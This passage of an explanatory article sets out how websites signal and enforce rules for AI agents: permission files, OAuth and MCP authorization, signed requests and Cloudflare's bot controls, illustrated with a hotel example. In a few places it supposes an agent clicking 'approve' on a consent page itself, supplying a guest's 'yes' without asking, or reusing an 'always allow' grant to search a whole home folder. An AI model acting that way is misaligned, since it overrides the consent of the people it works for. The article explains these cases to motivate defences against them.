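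These results suggest, but don't prove, that sites punish agents for declaring themselves. The researchers sent no undeclared program as a control, so some sites may have refused every automated visitor, or every visitor from that network. Their programs were also unknown to bot-management services, and a well-known agent might do better. The company behind the study has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. Still, the results give developers little reason to expect that sites will treat agents better for declaring themselves.

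A site may also publish a file to help AI systems and still block agents. About a quarter of the sites that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could observe had an llms.txt file, which helps AI systems navigate a site, yet some of those sites refused a declared agent. One plausible reason is that marketing staff write the file while a security team or hosting company runs the firewall.

Marro and colleagues concede that the bargain doesn't suit sites that live on advertising. An agent that obeys every rule still doesn't look at the adverts, so its visit costs the site money. For such sites they suggest charging for automated access or using signals such as AIPREF's. Cloudflare has since begun to treat pages with adverts differently too. On new domains, it now blocks bots that it classifies as agents from those pages by default, according to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues.

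The concession may apply to more sites than the paper suggests. Marro and colleagues count online shops among the sites most likely to welcome the file, but a large shop may also sell sponsored places in its search results, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product skips those too. The invented hotel is close to the ideal case because it earns money from a booking whether a person or an agent makes it. At many real hotels, however, the booking form belongs to an outside company on another domain, so that company would have to publish the payment rule instead of the hotel.

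### Adoption since January 2026

The paper came with two reference tools: the Python library and a generator that takes instructions such as "don't let agents register an account", crawls the site and writes the matching rules. These tools show that the idea is feasible, but not that agents will use it, and the paper didn't test whether agents comply.

No such trial seems to have followed, and no large AI provider appears to have announced support, including Microsoft, where two of the paper's authors work. In March 2026 LAS-WG still marked the specification as a work in progress. Cloudflare's scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, which Jesus and Morrison described in April, did not check for agent-permissions.json. It did check for two newer files that advertise a site's APIs and tools, and found them on fewer than 15 sites between them.

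The specification may also be hard to extend. Marro and colleagues write that later versions can add verbs and modifiers, which older agents may ignore. But LAS-WG's schema rejects any file that contains a field or verb it doesn't define. If the hotel used a new modifier in one rule, an older agent would discard the whole file, including the payment rule, and fall back on its own safety policies. Ignoring the modifier could be worse, because if the modifier set a condition, the agent would treat the rule as unconditional permission.

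Browser makers and shops have put more effort into a different approach, WebMCP, which lets a page offer functions, such as a room search, that an agent can call directly. Search Engine Journal reports that Chrome opened a public trial on 9 June. In August, Shopify supplied sites that supported WebMCP, and OpenAI supplied an agent that could use them. WebMCP is also at an early stage, but unlike agent-permissions.json, it already has large companies supporting it for both websites and agents.

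### llms.txt, ai.txt and agents.txt

Several other files have similar names but different purposes. The best known is llms.txt, which dates from September 2024. It gives language models a description of a site and links to its important pages. The hotel could use it to point assistants to /rooms, but a link in llms.txt doesn't grant permission, and may lead to a page the assistant isn't allowed to fetch. *From robots.txt to ai.txt* (Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues) surveyed about four million domains and found some llms.txt files that linked to content the same sites' access rules blocked.

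The ai.txt file concerns the use of content. At least three proposals have had that name. The most recent, *AI.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026), is an Internet-Draft from June 2026 that lets a site allow or deny training, scraping, indexing and caching, and state licence terms. It covers much of what AIPREF does but has a different default, which denies training if a site publishes the file without a line about it. It has no rule for clicking or paying. *terms.txt* dismisses both ai.txt and llms.txt as "declarations with nothing behind them", which is fair about enforcement, though llms.txt was never meant to restrict anybody.

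Even more proposals have used the name agents.txt. *AGENTS.TXT* (Dutta, 2025) proposed a policy file for automated clients, but that draft expired in April 2026. Van Veen renamed a separate proposal *agent-manifest.txt* in March 2026 because so many projects were already using agents.txt. Two more proposals then used the name anyway. An agent that finds a file called agents.txt may have to guess which format it is in.

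*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file that sorts visitors into classes, such as personal agents, subscribers' agents and training crawlers, and sets different terms for each. Bandara and colleagues say that their file, unlike robots.txt, "is not an honor system", because agents would declare their identity and purpose in headers that the server checks. They propose signatures to prove identity. But a signature can't prove purpose, so a training crawler that declared "personal-use" would get the terms meant for personal agents.

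The other, *AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026), is an Internet-Draft that expires on 14 December 2026. It lists what agents can do on a site, rather than what they can't, and gives each function's address, required login and suggested rate limit. The hotel could list a room search that is open to everyone and a booking function that requires a login. The draft has no field for human confirmation, so the payment rule would have to go into a free-text description. Later proposals come closer to expressing that rule. *AgentManifest* (Jernalczyk, 2026) includes consent requirements for what agents do on a site. *BotCentral Card* (2026) has separate answers for "retrieve", "train" and "act", but a yes or no to "act" can't distinguish checking a room from paying for it.

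Cardillo's draft describes such a file as "not a trust boundary". Servers must enforce every restriction themselves, whatever the file contains. The hotel can restrict a booking function that requires a login, because its server can refuse requests without the right credentials, but it can't restrict agents' use of a button on a public web page, where an agent's click looks just like a guest's.

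## OAuth scopes, APIs and the Model Context Protocol

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. It is both a signal and an access control because software can read which permissions a request needs, and the service's server refuses requests that go beyond what the person approved. With OAuth, the hotel could enforce its payment rule itself instead of relying on the agent's provider. This only works for agents that use an API instead of clicking through the hotel's web pages.

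### An OAuth authorization, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which a traveller lets an online calendar read an itinerary held by an airline. In OAuth's terms, the calendar is the client and the airline's server is the resource server. An authorization server logs the traveller in, asks for consent and issues an access token, which the client attaches to its requests. Each token carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "read itineraries".

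Suppose the hotel adds guest accounts and an API with three scopes: `availability:read`, `bookings:create` and `payments:create`. A guest asks an assistant to book a double room for 4 March.

1. The assistant's software opens the hotel's authorization page in the guest's browser and asks for availability:read and bookings:create.
2. The guest logs in on that page, reads the two permissions and approves them. The assistant never receives the password.
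3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token.
4. The assistant sends the token with every API call. The hotel's server checks that the token is genuine and current, and that its scopes cover the call.

| API call | Scope it needs | Server's response |
|---|---|---|
| Search the calendar for 4 March | availability:read | 200, with the free rooms |
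| Reserve a double room | bookings:create | 200, with a booking number |
| Pay £140 | payments:create | 403, because the token lacks this scope |
| Any of these without a token | The same as above | 401 |

The refusal can name the missing scope:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="payments:create"
```

This is more helpful than a firewall's bare 403, because the assistant's software can work out what to ask for. The guest must then return to the hotel's page and approve the payment scope. The hotel receives that approval directly, whereas with agent-permissions.json it would have to rely on the provider's claim that the guest had confirmed.

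An agent that controls the guest's browser could still click "approve" itself. South and colleagues also note that OAuth has to keep working after the user has gone offline, so a payment token could outlast the booking and be used to pay for another one. The hotel could make payment tokens expire after a few minutes or a single use.

Requiring a login for the website's booking form wouldn't extend these checks to browser agents, because an agent working in the guest's logged-in browser needs no token. Amazon v. Perplexity involves this kind of agent.

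### API keys

An API key is a fixed string that a service gives to a developer, whose program sends it with each request. If the hotel gave a key to the company behind an assistant, the hotel's server could recognise that company's requests, limit their total number and cancel the key if the company misbehaved.

The key is the same for every guest, though, so it can't show whether a particular guest has consented. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, point out that static keys offer no standard way for users to log in, consent and link their accounts. A key is good enough for checking which rooms are free, since the hotel shows that to everybody. If the request were for a payment, the hotel would know which company had sent it but not whether any guest had agreed to it.

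### How MCP applies OAuth

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, such as a room search, and an MCP client inside the AI application calls them. In its July 2026 release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is dated 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the planned date for the next version. The current rules on access, in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), are optional and apply to servers that clients reach over the web. A server on the user's computer should take its credentials from the local environment instead.

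An assistant that has never dealt with the hotel must first find out where to send the guest to log in. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) describes the process:

1. The client sends a request without a token, and the hotel's MCP server answers with a 401.
2. The response can include the address of a metadata file. If it doesn't, the client tries standard addresses under /.well-known/.
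3. The metadata file lists at least one authorization server. The client picks one and fetches that server's own metadata.
4. The client checks that the issuer named in the metadata matches the address it started from. This stops an attacker's server from posing as somebody else's.

The client then opens the login page in the guest's browser, much as in the ordinary OAuth flow. Its request must include a "resource" value, the address of the MCP server it is requesting access to. The hotel's server must reject tokens meant for any other server and must not pass them on.

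This rule matters because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Suppose the assistant also connects to a tour company that uses the same authorization server. Without the rule, a dishonest tour company could use the token it received to book rooms in the guest's name.

If the assistant later needs to pay, the hotel's server sends the 403 shown earlier. The client adds payments:create to the scopes it has already requested, asks the guest to approve the combined set, and retries the call. This "step-up" procedure was introduced in the November 2025 version, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). It only adds scopes, so the new token still permits payments after the guest has paid, until it expires.

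The rule for choosing the initial scopes could also lead assistants to request more access than they need at first. If the 401 doesn't list the scopes the client needs, the client requests every scope in the hotel's metadata file. Under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal, but an owner might reasonably list everything the API supports. Every assistant would then ask for permission to pay before checking the calendar.

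The July version also changed how a tool can stop in the middle of a call to ask the user something. The hotel's payment tool could return a request to confirm £140 and the cancellation terms, and the client would repeat the call with the guest's answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it. The hotel could show the guest the exact price this way, but the answer would come through the assistant's software, which could supply a "yes" without asking. On an OAuth consent page, the guest answers the hotel directly, but an ordinary scope doesn't include the price.

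### Authorization on real MCP servers

Many MCP servers don't use any of this. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers on the internet and checked how each controlled access:

| Access method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server may be open on purpose, and the hotel might well leave its room search open. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

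*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers (91.8 percent) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70 percent in Zhou and colleagues' study. The difference probably has more to do with how each team found its servers than with any change over time. Across a larger pool of 640 servers, *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without requiring credentials.

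Zhou and colleagues tested the OAuth implementations of 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Some flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common kind, found on 96.6 percent of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets an unfamiliar client register itself automatically.

That result is less general than it looks because the researchers tested only servers that supported dynamic registration. Fewer than half of the OAuth servers did, and most of those were duplicates or impossible to test. The July 2026 version of the specification discourages dynamic registration in favor of having clients identify themselves with a web address where the authorization server can read their details. But Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

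Controlling a client's access to a server is separate from controlling what the server can then do. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found network operations in 1,438 and system operations, such as starting other programs, in 1,237, with little to confine them. These are counts of what the code could do, and some tools, such as a weather tool, need to use the network. The more worrying finding is that such servers often run on the user's own computer with the user's full privileges, so OAuth scopes wouldn't restrict them.

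### WebMCP

An MCP server is separate from the hotel's website, whereas WebMCP's tools are part of the web page. PPC Land describes them as JavaScript functions and annotated HTML forms. According to *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026), the page needs no API key or separate server. The tools don't replace OAuth, though. They run inside the page the guest has open, so the hotel's server presumably receives their requests as part of the guest's own visit. If the hotel offers a search tool but no payment tool, the agent can still click the payment button.

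Brosset (2026), who works on Microsoft's Edge browser, describes a WebMCP feature meant to prevent an agent from completing a purchase without asking the user first. As with agent-permissions.json, the hotel would rely on software on the guest's side to request confirmation.

Chrome's public trial of WebMCP covers versions 149 to 156. According to Tiwari, in late August 2026 Edge users had to turn WebMCP on in a setting, and Firefox and Safari had not committed to supporting it. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is not a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard and is not on the path to becoming one. Calls need an open tab, according to The Drop Times' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*, so an agent that runs without a visible browser can't use WebMCP.

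### What a scope can't express

A scope covers a kind of operation, not its details. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers. If the person agrees, the agent can transfer any amount to anybody. The researchers simulated calls that kept the operation but changed the amount or the recipient, and ordinary scopes allowed all of them.

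Sharma and colleagues argue that narrower OAuth scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", can't work in general, because amounts, recipients and dates combine in too many ways. Some values also don't exist yet when the user gives consent. If the task is to pay a quarter of one account's balance from another account, nobody knows the amount until the agent has looked up the balance.

Rich Authorization Requests, an existing extension to OAuth, lets a request include concrete values. The hotel could use it to ask a guest to approve a payment of £140 for a particular booking. Sharma and colleagues object that each call would then need its own approval. That is a good reason not to use it for a task with twenty small steps, but the hotel wants a separate approval for each payment, and guests pay for rooms too rarely to tire of approving them.

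The researchers' own proposal, PAuth, sends the user's task to the service, which uses a language model to work out which call the task implies. Any other call triggers a question to the user. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper calls. However, the researchers built the benchmark themselves and assumed that every task was unambiguous, unlike requests such as "Find me somewhere quiet near the harbour". A hotel using PAuth would also have to run a language model, and guests would have to let the hotel read their instructions.

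Scopes can also be hard to rank. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the operations each permission allows. For about 30 percent of the tasks Xu generated for Microsoft Graph, the main API for Microsoft 365, there was no single smallest sufficient permission, because two or more would work and each allowed something the others didn't. For tasks built from Google's own groupings of operations, the share was 3.2 percent.

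An agent can read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data service, with either of two minimal permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services but lets the agent change data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Which is safer depends on whether the owner is more worried about data being damaged or disclosed.

Permissions with the same risk rating can also differ widely in how many endpoints they reach. An agent that has to list and create permission grants in Microsoft Graph can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints or one that reaches 11, and Microsoft gives both its highest risk rating, level 4.

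Xu also had six frontier models choose among permissions. The models picked a minimal permission in 99 percent of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1 percent they picked one that another option matched or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. The tasks came from the companies' tables, not from real use, so these percentages don't measure how often working agents face such choices.

### Permissions wider than the task

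People often approve more access than a task needs because the next task will need different access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that summarises the open issues in one code repository, which requires only read access. The user then asks it to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the request after that may concern another repository. A single broad permission saves the user from approving each change, but it leaves the agent with write access while it reads text that strangers have posted.

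App developers may ask for too much access. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found that many third-party apps for Microsoft 365 requested access to a whole organisation's data, such as permission to read and change its entire staff directory. Customers often can't find out in advance what access an app will request. Of more than 8,000 apps, only 1,069 had both a description and a list of permissions that the researchers could obtain. The study covers apps in general, not only AI agents, but the same permission system governs both.

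An app's access depends on the kind of consent as well as the scope. In Microsoft 365, a "delegated" permission limits an app to what the signed-in user can access. An "application" permission works without a signed-in user and can cover everyone's mailboxes, so it typically needs an administrator's approval.

MCP applications add their own consent prompts, which usually let the user allow a tool once or always. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tires of the prompts and chooses "always allow" for a file-search tool while the agent is looking for a price list. The agent can later use the same tool to search the user's whole home folder without asking again. MCP requires applications to get consent before calling a tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

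Li and colleagues built a replacement, ConLeash, that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder. In a study with 16 participants, people chose these limited "always allow" options 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited ones under the usual prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. The sample was small and the researchers were testing their own tool, but the result suggests that people grant lasting permission more readily when its limits are clear.

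### Separate tokens for the user and the agent

An ordinary access token doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent made a request. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one client calls one service directly. Agents may act hours after the person consents and call several services in a chain. Developers often let the agent reuse the user's token or give it a broad API key, so the service can't tell the agent's actions from the user's.

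South and colleagues propose that an agent should present three linked tokens:

- a user ID token, which identifies the person and is the same kind that people already use to log in to websites;
- an agent ID token, which identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits;
- a delegation token, which the user signs to authorise that agent, and which can include a goal, limits on its actions and an expiry time.

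A guest would register the assistant with an identity provider, a service that verifies people's identities, and sign the delegation. The hotel could check all three tokens and then apply its payment rule only to agents. Its records would also identify the assistant that made the booking and the guest it acted for, which would help in a dispute.

The limits would still need to be precise. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to enforce on their own, so they suggest that a language model translate them into formal rules for the user to approve. They focus on which resources an agent may use, such as a folder or an account, because ordinary software can check this reliably. An action's purpose is harder to check. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a similar proposal, includes a field for purpose, with "Email management assistant" as an example,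 but a server can't determine from that phrase whether forwarding a particular message is part of managing somebody's email.

Separate tokens also don't settle whose permissions an agent should use when it works for a group. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a shared chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the finance chief can, so it may reveal salaries to everyone in the channel.

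These proposals help only if agents present the tokens, because an agent that logs in as the guest without presenting its own token still looks like the guest. MCP doesn't yet have a standard way to recognise agents either. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) says that MCP's authorization is still "built around a person approving access in a browser" and lists agent identity and delegation as work to come. Signed requests, a different technique, can identify the software without identifying its user.

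### How Slack narrowed its API

A service can restrict what outside apps do with a user's data, even if the user has consented. In December 2024, Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, made explicit that outside developers could not use its data to train large language models. On 29 May 2025, it changed its API terms and cut the rate at which many apps could read messages.

Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) explains that the new terms allow companies to distribute commercial apps only through the Slack Marketplace, where Slack reviews them. New installations of commercial apps from outside the Marketplace can request message history once a minute and get at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying a million messages would take about 46 days. Slack's notices differ on existing installations. One version postpones their limits from September 2025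 to March 2026, while another exempts them.

The change disrupted companies whose AI products search customers' messages. Dust, which connects AI assistants to workplace tools, told customers that it was rebuilding its Slack integration and working with Slack on a Marketplace listing. A listing would restore the higher rate limits, but Dust says the Marketplace terms prohibit bulk indexing and enterprise search. Morgan's *Salesforce Rivals Blocked From Using Slack Data* reports that the search company Glean was among the first affected and that outside firms must delete fetched messages immediately after using them.

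Slack said it wanted to stop "bulk exfiltration of data by unvetted third-party applications". This is a real risk, particularly when many apps ask for broad permissions. It explains the lower rate limits for unreviewed apps better than it explains a ban on indexing by apps Slack has reviewed. Whatever its purpose, that ban also protects Salesforce from competitors.

Slack's customers also lost the ability to let Dust index their own messages simply by approving the right scopes. Slack's server can enforce the rate limits, but once a developer has a copy of the messages, the rules on deletion and training depend on the developer's compliance and on Slack's willingness to enforce its contract.

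## Signed requests, blocking and payment at the network edge

OAuth protects the hotel's API, but many agents will visit its ordinary web pages, where the server has little besides the user-agent string to identify them. If the owner admits one assistant by name, any program that uses the name gets in too. Network addresses are better evidence, but Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) that cloud customers share them and that buying a dedicated block is expensive and slow. Their draft describes Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which an agent signs its requests cryptographically.

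### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth builds on RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*, the IETF's general specification for signing parts of a web request. The operator signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

Suppose the company behind an assistant owns the domain assistant.example:

1. The company generates the two keys and publishes the public one in a file at assistant.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory.
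2. A guest asks about 4 March. The assistant's software prepares a request for the hotel's calendar, signs parts of it with the private key and adds three headers.
3. The hotel's server reads the address in the Signature-Agent header, fetches the key file from there and finds the key that the request names. It can keep a copy of the file for later requests.
4. The server checks the signature. If it is valid, the server applies the owner's rule for assistant.example.

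The request might look like this, with the key's identifier and the signature shortened:

```
GET /availability?date=2027-03-04 HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796468400;expires=1796468460;
                 keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:k2qV...:
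```

"@authority" stands for the hotel's hostname, so this signature would fail at any other site. The two long numbers are times in seconds, one minute apart.

A signature that covers only the hostname stays valid for every page on the hotel's site until it expires. Meunier and Major therefore recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, and suggest that agents also sign the method and path. *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, reports that Cloudflare recommends a lifetime of about a minute. The signature covers a form's contents only if the agent adds a digest of them, so without one the hotel shouldn't treat it as proof of the dates or price in a booking.

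If a request arrives unsigned, the server can answer with a 403 and an Accept-Signature header that lists the parts it wants signed.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at assistant.example signed the request. If the hotel knows which company controls that domain, it can reasonably conclude that the company's software sent the request. If the domain is unfamiliar, the hotel learns only that the request came from the same party as earlier requests signed under that domain. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them, so it isn't meant to stop an operator from dropping one domain and starting again under another.

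The signature doesn't identify the guest or show that the guest approved anything. A signed request to submit the payment form looks the same whether or not anyone pressed a confirm button. The signature also doesn't establish the agent's purpose. The IETF's companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a card on which an operator can state its identity, purpose and expected request rate, but this information is self-reported.

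The hotel may care about a party other than the operator. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that an ordinary crawler works for one company, while an agent in a rented cloud browser works for whoever is instructing it. A signature from the browser service identifies neither the developer nor the guest. In Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement, *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker propose that such services add a header naming the party behind the request, such as `Forwarded: for="openai"`. The hotel would have to trust the service to fill it in truthfully.

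An unsigned request doesn't prove who sent it. For example, signatures would not have settled Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity, because the dispute was over requests from a client that didn't identify itself.

### Who signs and who checks

The protocol is unfinished. An IETF working group has taken it on, and the current version, from September 2026, expires on 5 March 2027. That version replaced an individual draft that Meunier and Major last revised on 18 August. According to *web-bot-auth*, the group was supposed to send its specifications to the IETF's steering group by 30 April 2026, but it evidently missed that target.

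Some companies already use signed requests. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* documentation lists signatures as a way to verify both crawlers and agents. *web-bot-auth* reports that Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel also check them, and that Vercel lists OpenAI's Operator agent as a verified bot. Edge Network's *Verified AI agents* reports that Google signs requests from its AI browsing agent but not from Googlebot. Edge Network, which sells bot detection, calls adoption "early and uneven". The hotel could use signatures today to admit particular agents, but if it refused every unsigned crawler, it would block Googlebot and lose its place in Google's results.

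### How Cloudflare turns a preference into a refusal

A small hotel is unlikely to write its own code for checking signatures. It can leave the checks to a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers that receives a site's traffic first, answers some requests from stored copies and passes the rest on. The CDN can return a 403 at this outer layer, called the edge, before the request reaches the hotel's server.

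Cloudflare lets customers on every plan, including the free one, set rules for three kinds of bot behaviour. "Search" means building an index to answer later queries, "Training" means collecting content to train or fine-tune a model, and "Agent" means acting for a person, usually in real time. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, blocking a category stops the verified bots in it and some unverified bots that behave similarly.

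The Agent category includes ChatGPT-User and AI systems that operate a browser, so one setting controls both the third and fourth of the hotel owner's wishes. The owner can't allow agents on the calendar page while blocking them from the payment page. Cloudflare tracks a separate behaviour called "Transact", for software that completes checkouts, but it isn't one of the three basic settings.

According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, a program must identify itself reliably and behave well to become a "Verified" bot. It can identify itself with a signature, with a published list of IP addresses and a stable user-agent string, or through a reverse lookup of its IP address. Good behaviour includes obeying robots.txt and keeping to a reasonable request rate. Cloudflare used to let verified bots in by default, but since July 2026 it has let them in only if the site allows their category. Lee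 and Becker say that Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default.

Cloudflare can withdraw this status from a bot, or from all of a company's bots after repeated violations. Ignoring robots.txt can therefore bring a penalty, which the file alone cannot enforce. It is less clear how consistently Cloudflare applies its conditions. It names ChatGPT-User as a typical agent, although OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to that fetcher. It also lists ignoring a "crawl-delay" line as an example of a violation by an AI crawler, but Google ignores those lines.

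### Disallowing and blocking AI training

Cloudflare announced in July that, from 15 September, any site that blocked training would also block mixed-use crawlers, including Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot. The hotel would therefore have disappeared from Google if it had refused training.

When the date came, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training instead. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes the four choices that site owners now have:

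| Training setting | GPTBot and other training-only crawlers | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere, so they can't crawl for search |

Disallow AI Training thus controls access for OpenAI's training crawler but only signals a preference to Google's. Cloudflare writes that a robots.txt directive "cannot identify who is crawling", whereas its network can. But once Cloudflare has let Googlebot take a page for search, it cannot stop Google from training on the copy.

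Cloudflare makes the exception for a crawler that combines search and training only if it meets four conditions, which Lee lists in *Say it once*. The operator must honour a refusal of training in robots.txt, offer an opt-out from AI summaries, show owners which of their pages it made available for training, and demonstrate publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results. The hotel would learn more from the page-by-page reports than from its own log, but it would be relying on the operator to report accurately.

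Cloudflare calls crawlers that qualify "Accountable", and it seems to have given Microsoft the label early. Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs, while Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending. According to Rijo, Microsoft aims to support it in early 2027. Until then, a hotel that chooses this setting admits Bingbot even though Microsoft doesn't read the hotel's opt-out request.

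Since 15 September, Block has been designed to shut out search crawlers as well, and Fox warns owners who want to stay in search to choose Disallow AI Training instead. Before the change, on 4 August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) relayed an anecdotal claim that Cloudflare's training block was keeping sites out of Google's index. That is hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's statement that the block did not apply to mixed-use crawlers at the time, so those sites may have had some other problem. Rijo reports that 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and that their earlier blocks now become the robots.txt rule, so search crawlers should still be able to reach them.

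Cloudflare also changed the defaults. Under the July plan, new domains would have blocked training and agent bots on pages with ads. Under the plan in Lee's post of 21 August, most new sites block nothing by default, and training is set to Disallow if the owner says the site earns money from ads. Lee mentions no default block on agents, so the one that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues described seems to come from the plan Cloudflare abandoned. The hotel's site carries no ads, so its owner would have to change the settings to refuse training.

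Cloudflare also writes the matching lines into robots.txt by default for new customers. Lee explains that some crawlers treat a mismatch between a site's file and its firewall as a reason to ignore the file. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that three settings can't express a policy for each crawler. Lee accepts that limit and tells owners with special arrangements to switch the feature off. That may include the hotel's owner, because Lee's sample file disallows an invented "MixedUseBot-Extended", presumably a stand-in for Google-Extended. Disallowing Google-Extended would also stop Gemini from grounding its answers in the hotel's site.

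### Pay per Crawl and the 402 response

A site can also answer a crawler with a price. In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private test of Pay per Crawl, which uses the long-neglected status code 402, "Payment Required". A crawler that asks for a page without offering to pay gets a response like this:

```
HTTP/2 402
crawler-price: USD 0.01
```

If the crawler repeats the request with a header to accept the price, it gets a 200 response and the page. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl*, the company acts as merchant of record, the formal seller that handles the payments. Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* says a crawler must adopt Web Bot Auth before it can take part, and its operator must connect an account with Stripe, a payments company. Cloudflare needs the crawler's signature to know whom to charge.

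Will Allen, a vice president at Cloudflare, describes the 402 response as a "yes, if" in Stack Overflow's *How pay per crawl is reshaping data monetization* (2026). A crawler that won't pay doesn't get the page, so for that crawler the 402 works like a 403 with an explanation. PPC Land's *Cloudflare expands 402 payment protocol for AI crawler communication* reports that Cloudflare customers have been able to customise the response and include licensing terms since August 2025.

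The owner can let each crawler in for free, charge it or block it, as PPC Land's *Cloudflare launches pay per crawl to monetize AI content access* explains. Cloudflare's *What is Pay Per Crawl?* adds that the price applies to a whole zone, usually a whole domain. The hotel could therefore charge GPTBot and let ChatGPT-User read the calendar for free, but it couldn't charge more for its photographs than for its directions page.

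Charging crawlers would hardly be worth the trouble for the hotel. If it has 60 pages and five training crawlers each buy all of them once a month at a cent a page, it earns $3 a month. A newspaper with millions of articles has much more to gain. The hotel's owner also doesn't want the photographs used for training, which rules out selling them to training crawlers.

Charging per fetch also brings in no money for answers written from stored copies. Cloudflare has since moved towards payment for use. In July 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reported a plan to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. This is closer to what publishers want to sell, but it requires someone to determine which pages shaped the answer, and the AI company is best placed to know. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes another new tool that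 lets a site charge people or bots for pages, datasets, APIs and MCP services.

### Who decides which agents get in

Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth to work without anyone's approval or any earlier relationship between an agent and a site, and the hotel could in principle check signatures on its own server. But most site owners will rely on someone else's list of acceptable signers, and Cloudflare asks operators to register their key files with it. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, considers the signatures a sound solution to a real problem but objects that the arrangement makes Cloudflare "the arbiter and on-ramp". Lee and Becker openly acknowledge this power, calling the loss of trusted status across more than 20 percent of web domains "a deterrent with teeth".

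This is a greater risk for small developers than for OpenAI. In 2025, Nemethi complained that operators had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare delisted programs that became inactive. A new agent can't easily build up traffic while sites are refusing it. Cloudflare says it has since opened up the process, and its published conditions now cover identification and conduct but not traffic volume. Meunier and Major add that signing favours small operators, because publishing a key is far cheaper than buying their own network addresses. Signing does make it cheaper to prove an identity, but a developer with a valid signature still needs Cloudflare to accept it.

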